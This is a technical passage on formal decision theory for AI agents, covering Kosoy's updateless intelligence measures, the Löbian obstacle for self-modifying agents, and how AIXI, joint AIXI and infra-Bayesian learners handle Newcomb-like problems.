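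Under the first explanation, which resembles the smoking lesion, conditioning gives P credit for wealth it did nothing to bring about. Under the second, intervening ignores the link between the program and the prediction. Kosoy similarly objected that the causal measure favours two-boxing in Newcomb's problem if the predictor fills the boxes before the intervention.

### The updateless measures

Kosoy's updateless criterion is meant to separate the two explanations. It compares two estimates of utility, each computed within a time T from the world's physics and a full record of its random events. The second estimate also uses the fact that the machine holds Q. With unlimited time this fact adds nothing, because one could work out from the physics which program would appear. With hardly any time, one can't make use of the information in either estimate. The fact raises the estimate most at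 some time in between, T*, when one can't yet predict the program but can work out what it leads to.

Q is "maximally UDT-intelligent" if it is the best program, with time T*, in the kind of world that gives rise to Q. The criterion does not rank the programs that fail it, and Kosoy left open whether any program meets it.

She later called this use of updateless decision theory unsatisfactory. In *Intelligence Metrics with Naturalized Induction using UDT*, she replaced it with a measure that gives every program a value:

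I(Q) = Σ w(H) · E(U | "H puts Q in the machine")

Each H is a program that computes a whole world, and w(H) is its prior weight. The weights don't depend on Q, so choosing P doesn't make rich worlds more likely, unlike in the evidential measure. Within each H, however, the supposition can affect everything that follows logically from the agent's program, including predictions made before that program existed.

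H already determines which program its machine holds, so the expectation inside the sum reflects uncertainty about mathematics. Kosoy calculates it by giving every statement a probability of one half and then ruling out any combination that leads to a contradiction within a certain proof length. She uses the greatest length at which "H puts Q in the machine" still has a probability above zero, so the reasoning stops just before it would disprove that supposition.

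If the relevant proofs have suitable lengths, the three measures compare as follows.

| | Conditioning | Intervening | Kosoy's later measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wealth comes first | P 8, Q 1 | P 4, Q 5 | P 4, Q 5 |
| A patron predicts the program | P 8, Q 1 | P 4, Q 5 | P 8, Q 1 |

Only the last measure gives different values for the two explanations, but it can go wrong if the proofs have other lengths. Suppose wealth comes first, and H has a short proof that a poor world's machine holds Q but only a long proof that the world is poor. The reasoning stops before it establishes that the world is poor. Supposing that the machine holds P then implies that the world is rich, so the measure again credits P with the wealth. The measure gives the right dependence if the steps of the proof happen to come in the right order. Proof search has a similar difficulty in the five-and-ten problem.

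A commenter suggested a general version of this worry, that stopping the logic early might solve the five-and-ten problem but create other problems. Kosoy answered that the method works in simple examples, where it is easy to prove what each action leads to and hard to prove which action the agent will take. She added that the programmer doesn't know their own decision algorithm with certainty, and that the sum over H includes this uncertainty.

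AIXI is a simple optimal agent for Legg's measure, but Kosoy found no comparable description of the best program for her later measure. A physical machine has to carry out the program's calculations, which take time and have side effects, so one can't work out what the best program would do without taking both into account.

### When the program has to judge its successors

An AI that rewrites itself has to evaluate programs that may reason at least as well as it does. Fallenstein and Soares studied an agent that takes an action only if it can prove the action is at least as good as some default, and otherwise takes the default. An action may include replacing the agent's code.

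Suppose the agent considers replacing itself with a successor of the same design, whose default action is just as good. The successor will take either its default or an action that it has proved to be at least as good, so the replacement is safe if what the successor proves is true. If both use the same formal system, the agent would have to prove in that system that whatever the system proves is true. By Löb's theorem, this is impossible in general if the system is consistent. An agent that uses ZFC therefore can't justify even obviously safe changes to itself in this way. Fallenstein and Soares call this the Löbian obstacle.

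Adding an axiom that the successor's proofs are sound makes the system inconsistent if both agents use it. It also leads to bad decisions. Suppose the agent wants a button pressed and doesn't care when. It can press the button now, or wait and face the same choice at the next step. It reasons that if it waits, its later self will either press the button or prove that the button will get pressed anyway, so it waits. It reasons the same way at every later step and never presses the button. This is called the "procrastination paradox". The agent that uses ZFC can't trust its later self enough to wait, so it presses the button.

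Orseau and Ring's ranking handles this case correctly. If utility is 1 once someone has pressed the button and 0 before that, a program that waits forever has a value of zero and ranks below one that presses the button. But the ranking doesn't provide a method of reasoning that would lead an agent to the better program.

Fallenstein and Soares describe two partial remedies. The agent could use a stack of formal systems, each of which justifies relying on the one below it, but an agent that starts seven levels above ZFC can then justify only seven rewrites. Or it could use an infinite sequence of systems, each of which justifies relying on the next, but only for claims of a restricted form, such as that some computable property holds at every step. This permits any number of rewrites, and it suits agents that give less weight to later utility, because comparisons of their total utility fit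 the restricted form.

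## Whether an agent can learn the dependence from experience

An agent that has not been told how the world depends on it, and has not proved it, might still learn this from experience. It would start with a prior over the possible dependences, act, and give more weight to those that predicted what it then saw. This can work only if the agent's hypotheses include a dependence of the right kind and its experience can distinguish that dependence from the others.

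### What AIXI can and cannot represent

Marcus Hutter's AIXI is the standard ideal of such a learner. At each step t it takes an action aₜ and receives a percept eₜ, which consists of an observation and a reward. Each of its hypotheses is an environment ν, which gives the probability of a series of percepts for any series of actions:

ν(e₁…eₜ ‖ a₁…aₜ)

AIXI gives every computable environment some weight, and gives simpler ones more. It updates the weights by Bayes' rule and takes the action with the highest expected total reward. Wyeth and Hutter call AIXI dualistic because it assumes that it acts on the environment from outside and that nothing in the environment can overwrite its policy.

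The formula includes actions but not a policy. In *Purely Bayesian counterfactuals versus Newcomb's paradox*, Hoang (2020) states the restriction that the expected reward for an action must not depend on how likely AIXI was to choose it. A predictor that fills the opaque box more often for agents more likely to one-box violates this restriction.

AIXI could learn the dependence in some versions of Newcomb's problem. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) points out that the reward depends only on the action if the predictor guesses the action itself with a fixed accuracy and the agent can't randomise unpredictably. AIXI could then learn that $1 million nearly always follows one-boxing, and it would take one box. It could also learn about a predictor that extrapolates from past choices. If one-boxing today fills tomorrow's box, giving up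 $1,000 now leads to a larger reward later.

Another reason AIXI can't learn about a predictor that simulates it is that AIXI isn't computable, so none of the programs among its hypotheses can simulate it. Vanessa Kosoy explains in an interview on the podcast AXRP that practical learners have a similar limit. An agent needs more computation than any one of its hypotheses because it has to work with all of them, so none of them can contain a perfect model of the agent.

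### Newcomb's problem every day

Suppose an agent plays Newcomb's problem every day and one-boxes with probability p. Each morning the predictor samples one choice from the agent's current policy and fills the opaque box if the sample is "one box". The agent then draws its real choice separately. The box is full with probability p whichever choice the agent draws, so two-boxing always pays $1,000 more on average. The policy as a whole earns

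EU(p) = 1,000,000p + 1,000(1 − p) = 1,000 + 999,000p

which is highest when p = 1.

| p | Average after one-boxing | Average after two-boxing | Average for the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | $950,000 | $951,000 | $950,050 |
| 0.5 | $500,000 | $501,000 | $500,500 |
| 0.05 | $50,000 | $51,000 | $50,950 |

A learner might estimate the value of each action from its rewards and increasingly take the action with the higher estimate. Such a learner moves down the table, and its income falls from about $950,000 a day towards $1,000. Even when its estimates are accurate at every stage, they don't reveal the mistake, because both actions lose value together as p falls.

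Learners of this kind are common in reinforcement learning, which trains agents by reward. Bell and colleagues studied them in decision processes where rewards and later states may depend on the agent's policy as well as its action. They proved that if the learner's estimates become accurate, it comes to take only the actions with the highest estimates, and its policy converges, then the final policy is ratifiable. In Newcomb's problem, two-boxing is the only ratifiable policy.

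The result requires the learner to keep trying both actions. If it stops exploring early enough, it may keep one-boxing forever and earn a million a day, because it never learns that two-boxing would pay slightly more. Knowing too little about the alternative is not a reliable way to do well in other problems.

Some learners never settle on a policy. In Death in Damascus, Death predicts from the agent's policy whether the agent will stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo, and goes to the same city. The best policy is to toss a fair coin. A learner that takes whichever action looks better, except when it occasionally explores, never chooses the two cities with equal probability, so it can't converge on this policy. Bell and colleagues found that a learner that shifts its probabilities more gradually reaches the best policy in an asymmetric version of the problem, if it reduces its randomness slowly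 enough. But they constructed a problem with three actions in which that kind of learner almost surely never converges.

Suppose engineers test a self-driving car by choosing careful or aggressive driving at random each day, without other drivers knowing which. Careful driving may come out well. But once people know that these cars always drive carefully, they may cut in front of them, which makes journeys longer. The experiment misses this because it measured the effect of a day's careful driving while other drivers' expectations stayed the same.

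A learner can avoid this mistake by assigning values to policies instead of actions. It might one-box for a month, two-box for a month, and compare its average earnings of $1,000,000 a day with $1,000 a day. Bell and colleagues mention this approach but leave open how practical it is.

With the predictor that reads DNA at birth, though, changing policy wouldn't change what is in the boxes, so two-boxing would earn $1,000 a day more in the experiment. A learner could therefore experiment flawlessly and still not find the policy that Cooper and colleagues' definition favours.

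*Extending Environments To Measure Self-Reflection In Reinforcement Learning* (2021) generalised these decision processes. Its environments can keep an untrained copy of the agent, train the copy on an invented history, and respond to what the copy does. In one example, the history is the agent's own, except that every reward is zero. An agent can't explore this dependence just by trying out policies, because the copy runs the agent's original learning algorithm.

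### Learners that predict their own actions

If a learner's hypotheses cover its own actions as well as its percepts, it can find correlations between them that AIXI has no way to express. Wyeth and Hutter's "joint AIXI" does this, and the evidential effect described earlier follows from how it weights its hypotheses. When it considers action a after a history h, the weight of hypothesis i is

wᵢ(h, a) = wᵢ · νᵢ(h, a) / Σⱼ wⱼ · νⱼ(h, a)

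where νᵢ(h, a) is the probability that the hypothesis gives to the history followed by that action.

An agent might have only two hypotheses, which it considers equally likely at first. Under the first, it takes one box nine times in ten and the opaque box is always full. Under the second, it takes both boxes nine times in ten and the opaque box is always empty. Conditioning on one-boxing raises the probability of a full box to 0.9, while conditioning on two-boxing lowers it to 0.1. One-boxing then has an expected value of $900,000, and two-boxing $101,000. The agent reaches these values without being told about a predictor or proving anything about one.

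But the advantage disappears with experience. After finding the box full once, the agent has ruled out the second hypothesis. Under the remaining one, the box is full whatever the agent does, so two-boxing now looks better by $1,000. As in the tickle defence, an agent that already knows what kind of agent it is gets no further evidence from its choice.

Wyeth and Hutter also asked whether joint AIXI learns ordinary environments. In about the simplest one possible, each percept repeats the action just taken, yet for some sequences of actions joint AIXI never settles on the right prediction. These sequences are uncomputable, and in the proof an adversary chooses them. Wyeth and Hutter considered this worst case because AIXI's hypotheses don't include the process that produces its own actions. When they rescaled its predictions so that the probabilities always added up to 1, joint AIXI learned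 to predict every deterministic environment, whatever the actions. They left open whether this extends to environments that involve chance, and whether joint AIXI would ever choose the sequences on which it fails.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) gives a fuller theory of agents that predict themselves. Its agents have beliefs about whole "universes", each including the agent, its surroundings and any other agents, along with how all of them learn. The main assumption, called a "grain of truth", is that the actual universe is among the agent's hypotheses. The agent's predictions then converge to the true probabilities, even if other agents keep changing.

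This assumption is hard to satisfy when agents predict each other, because each agent's hypotheses must include the other agent. Meulemans and colleagues satisfy it with reflective oracles, which are idealised devices that answer questions about programs, including programs that consult the same oracle. When a definite answer would lead to a contradiction, the oracle answers randomly. Wyeth and Hutter think highly of this approach, partly because a program can approximate such an oracle ever more closely, but they consider its need for unlimited computation a serious limitation.

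Agents of this kind can cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma between identical programs. Suppose an agent thinks its opponent will match its choice with probability s, whichever choice it makes. With the payoffs used earlier, cooperating has an expected payoff of 2s and defecting has an expected payoff of s + 3(1 − s), so the agent cooperates if s is above three quarters.

The prior supplies some of this similarity. If an agent's program takes 1,000 bits to describe, a universe with two unrelated programs of that length needs about 2,000 bits for them, while a universe with twins needs little more than 1,000. A prior that favours short descriptions therefore favours twins. Meulemans and colleagues proved that under such a prior an agent's policy always carries some information about its environment. This improves on leaving the dependence to whoever sets the problem, but the information may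 not be enough for a probability above three quarters.

They also proved that their agents approach a "subjective embedded equilibrium", in which each agent's policy is best according to its own beliefs about the universe and about how similar the others are. Those beliefs have to be accurate about what actually happens. Two copies that always defect will learn that both defect, but may never learn that if one had cooperated, the other would have too. Because these agents reason evidentially, they can also make the mistake in the smoking lesion problem.

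### Hypotheses that leave the predictor free

Kosoy and Alexander Appel developed infra-Bayesianism for learners whose hypotheses can't describe the whole world. An ordinary Bayesian hypothesis is a probability distribution over everything the agent might observe. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis is a set of distributions, and the agent values a policy by its worst expected result within the set. Suppose the world produces an endless string of bits. The hypothesis "every even-numbered bit is 0" contains every distribution for which this is true, with no restriction on the odd-numbered bits. A Bayesian has to predict the odd bits too. If its prior fits them badly, it may fail to learn the pattern in the even bits, as Kosoy explains in AXRP's *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*.

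A hypothesis for Newcomb's problem can likewise let the predictor guess anything. Kosoy and Appel add a rule that gives the agent infinite utility if it acts against the guess.

| | Predictor guessed one-boxing | Predictor guessed two-boxing | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | infinite | $1,000,000 |
| Take both boxes | infinite | $1,000 | $1,000 |

The agent takes one box. It never observes anything that contradicts the strange rule, because a perfect predictor never guesses wrong. Kosoy later found a less artificial version, in which the hypothesis has no possible outcomes after a wrong guess. Both versions exclude the same two entries of the payoff table as the typed form.

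According to Kosoy, if an agent plays a "pseudocausal" problem repeatedly and has the right hypothesis in its prior, its payoff converges to that of the best policy. Kosoy and Appel call a problem pseudocausal if what happens to the agent can't depend on what it would do in situations that have no chance of arising.

This excludes one version of the problem with two transparent boxes, in which the predictor considers only what the agent would do on seeing the large box full. Suppose the agent would then leave the small box. In the worst case, the predictor wrongly guesses that it would take both and leaves the large box empty. The agent never sees the large box full, so it can't prove the guess wrong. It can be sure of only $1,000, as if it had planned to take both boxes. The method works if the predictor considers only what the agent would do on seeing the large box empty, because an agent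 that then leaves the small box immediately disproves the guess that it would take both.

Adding some noise solves the harder version. If the predictor sometimes fills the box by mistake, a wrong guess has some chance of being discovered. The agent can also add noise to its own actions, as learners often do to explore. However, Kosoy calls the available fixes "a little hacky".

*Belief functions and decision theory*, a technical post in the same series, proves that for a single policy-dependent environment, worst-case planning chooses the same policies as updateless decision theory. The only condition is that changes to the policy in the distant future have little effect now. The post classes Newcomb's problem, counterfactual mugging and Death in Damascus as pseudocausal. It concedes that solving them this way is "cheating, in a sense", since this assumes the agent already has the correct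 hypothesis, and it treats learning as the more interesting question.

A policy learns a family of hypotheses if its worst-case value under each one approaches the best possible as the agent gives more weight to the distant future. The post proves that if any policy learns a family, the best policy for a prior over that family learns it too. This condition excludes traps, where one early mistake does permanent damage. The proof doesn't establish which families of policy-dependent hypotheses an agent can learn.

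Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, give rates of learning. In their framework, a model M assigns to each decision a convex set of distributions over outcomes, M(a), where convex means that any average of two members is also a member. In each round the world may pick any distribution from the set, even in response to the agent's past behaviour. Regret is the shortfall from the best guaranteed reward:

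regret = T · maxₐ f(a) − expected total reward over T rounds

where f(a) is the worst expected reward for decision a under M. The world must satisfy at least one of the learner's models, but no model has to describe it fully.

For worlds with finitely many states and actions, and episodes of fixed length, Appel and Kosoy prove that total regret grows at most in proportion to the square root of the number of episodes, apart from logarithmic factors. With 100 times as many episodes, their bound on average regret per episode falls to about a tenth of its value, compared with about a fifth under the best earlier bound. Their algorithm isn't computationally efficient, and they leave open whether an efficient one could do as well.

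In this framework, a "decision" may be a single action or a whole policy for an episode, and which one it is changes what the agent learns in repeated Newcomb. If a decision is an action, the model must allow the box to be full or empty after either action, because the predictor responds to p, the agent's probability of one-boxing. One-boxing guarantees nothing under this model, while two-boxing guarantees $1,000. If a decision is a choice of p, the model can specify that the box is full with probability p, and p = 1 guarantees $1,000,000 on average. The learner can find out which of its models are true, but its designer decides beforehand whether those models let outcomes depend on its policy.

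*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) describes the first working agent of this kind. Faced with boxes worth $10 and $1 and a predictor with accuracy α, the agent one-boxes whenever α is above 0.55, which is optimal. But it is given the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy at the start, so in this test "there is nothing to be learned". The result confirms that the agent calculates correctly when it is given the dependence.

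Another of their experiments shows a drawback of worst-case planning. An agent repeatedly chooses between two options, and in dangerous worlds the higher-reward option occasionally causes a loss of 1,000. When 99 per cent of worlds were dangerous, a Bayesian agent that thought only 1 per cent were had a median regret of about 610, compared with 10 for the infra-Bayesian agent. When only 1 per cent were dangerous and the Bayesian agent knew this, its median regret was 0.4, compared with 40 for the infra-Bayesian agent. The same caution could make an agent give up a real gain because one of its hypotheses allows an unlikely disaster.

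These agents still describe the world in terms of their own actions and observations. Kosoy and Appel's later theory, infra-Bayesian physicalism, starts from a description of the whole universe. The agent knows its source code and looks for places where the universe runs that code, then compares the inputs there with what it has observed. This addresses Nesov's problem directly, and again relies on the agent having an accurate description of itself.

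### A prediction based on the agent's own beliefs

Hoang proved that no agent can be guaranteed to choose well by its own estimates in every problem. The proof separates the part of an agent that forms beliefs from the part that decides, and assumes that the first is never completely certain what the second will do. It uses a problem with n boxes where, as in the earlier problem with ten, the prize is where the agent is unlikely to look. The agent believes that a predictor knows its beliefs and has put the prize in the first box that the agent thinks it has at most a 1/n chance of picking. The agent can work out which box that is, but it must also believe that it has at least a 1 − 1/n chance of picking another one.

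The theorem rules out a guarantee about individual actions, but there can still be a best policy. If the agent's beliefs match its policy, no policy wins more than 1/n of the time, and picking a box uniformly at random wins that often. An agent that picks this way knows the prize is in the first box and would rather take that box, so the best policy isn't ratifiable. Learners that assign values to single actions can't settle on it. The theorem doesn't apply to the infra-Bayesian results because they compare the agent with the best guaranteed value of a decision, which may be a whole policy.

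Hoang's analysis of Newcomb's problem is more useful for choosing a prior. The predictor has all the agent's data and perhaps more, and fills the box with probability ω, its estimate that the agent will one-box. One-boxing is better if

E(ω | one-box) − E(ω | two-box) > 1,000 / 1,000,000

Whether the agent should take one box or both depends on what it believes about the predictor's extra data, which it can't see. If the predictor has no extra data, the agent can already work out ω, so its choice is no evidence about what is in the box and it should take both. If the extra data make the predictor nearly omniscient, the agent should take only one.

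### Whether competence requires a model

Perhaps an agent that does well at enough tasks must have learned the dependence. Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, proves a theorem of this type. The agent bets on whether an action, tried n times in some state, will lead to a particular next state more than k times. An agent that bets well switches from yes to no when k is near the true average number of times this happens. An observer who sees its bets for every k can therefore estimate the probability that the action leads to that state.

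The estimate is accurate when the agent does well on average, even if it is imperfect and sometimes acts at random. With 10,000 attempts per bet and an average shortfall of 1 per cent from the best possible success rate, Nayebi's bound limits the average error to about 0.03. The agent's behaviour must therefore contain an approximate model of what its actions do. Nayebi also proves that agents that see only part of the state need memory that tracks the differences relevant to their bets.

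The setting assumes fixed probabilities P(s′ | s, a) for the next state s′, given the current state s and the action a, so it doesn't include dependence on policy. In repeated Newcomb, the chance p of finding a full box after two-boxing changes with the agent's policy, so there is no fixed probability to learn. The learner that gradually shifts to two-boxing can have accurate estimates for both actions throughout, so an agent can predict the effects of its actions well without knowing the effects of its policy.

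Nayebi's theorem has a limit even where the probabilities are fixed. Suppose a hidden fair coin determines whether the next state is 0 or 1. In one world the agent's action makes no difference, while in another, action 1 reverses the coin's result and action 0 leaves it alone. In both worlds, each action leads to each state half the time, so no bet on frequencies can distinguish them. But if the agent took action 0 and reached state 1, action 1 would have led to state 1 in the first world and state 0 in the second.

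### Decisions that happen only once

In a single Newcomb's problem, the agent sees the result of only one choice. Suppose it takes one box and finds the million. Of the four dependency hypotheses about the opaque box, this rules out "empty regardless" and "empty if I one-box, full if I two-box". It leaves "full regardless", under which two-boxing would have been better, and "full if I one-box, empty if I two-box", under which two-boxing would have been much worse. The agent has the best evidence this game can provide but still doesn't know whether it chose well.

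The choice therefore depends on the prior. Let r be the prior probability that the box is full only if the agent one-boxes, and s the prior probability that it is full only if the agent two-boxes. One-boxing is better if r − s is above one in a thousand. The agent doesn't need much confidence in the predictor, but it needs a reason to think that predictors that reward one-boxing are more likely than predictors that reward two-boxing. A prior that favors short descriptions might give it that reason if the predictor resembles the agent or runs its code.

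Records of other people's games may show that one-boxers usually leave rich, but they help the agent only if it also assumes that the predictor treats it as it treated those players, and that the pattern arises because the predictions depend on the player's policy. The correlation alone does not establish that dependence, since records of smokers show a strong correlation too.

Playing Newcomb's problem repeatedly gives an agent more evidence, but it can change the problem. If the predictor learns from earlier rounds, one-boxing now makes later boxes more likely to be full. That benefit doesn't establish what the same agent should do in a single game with a predictor that has read its code.

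In a single counterfactual mugging, an agent that has lost the toss never sees whether the predictor would have paid. An infra-Bayesian agent with the right hypothesis in its prior would still hand over the $100, because its update rule still counts the value of possibilities it has ruled out. If its prior contained only hypotheses in which the predictor's payment on heads didn't depend on its answer, it would refuse, and no observation after losing the toss would correct it.
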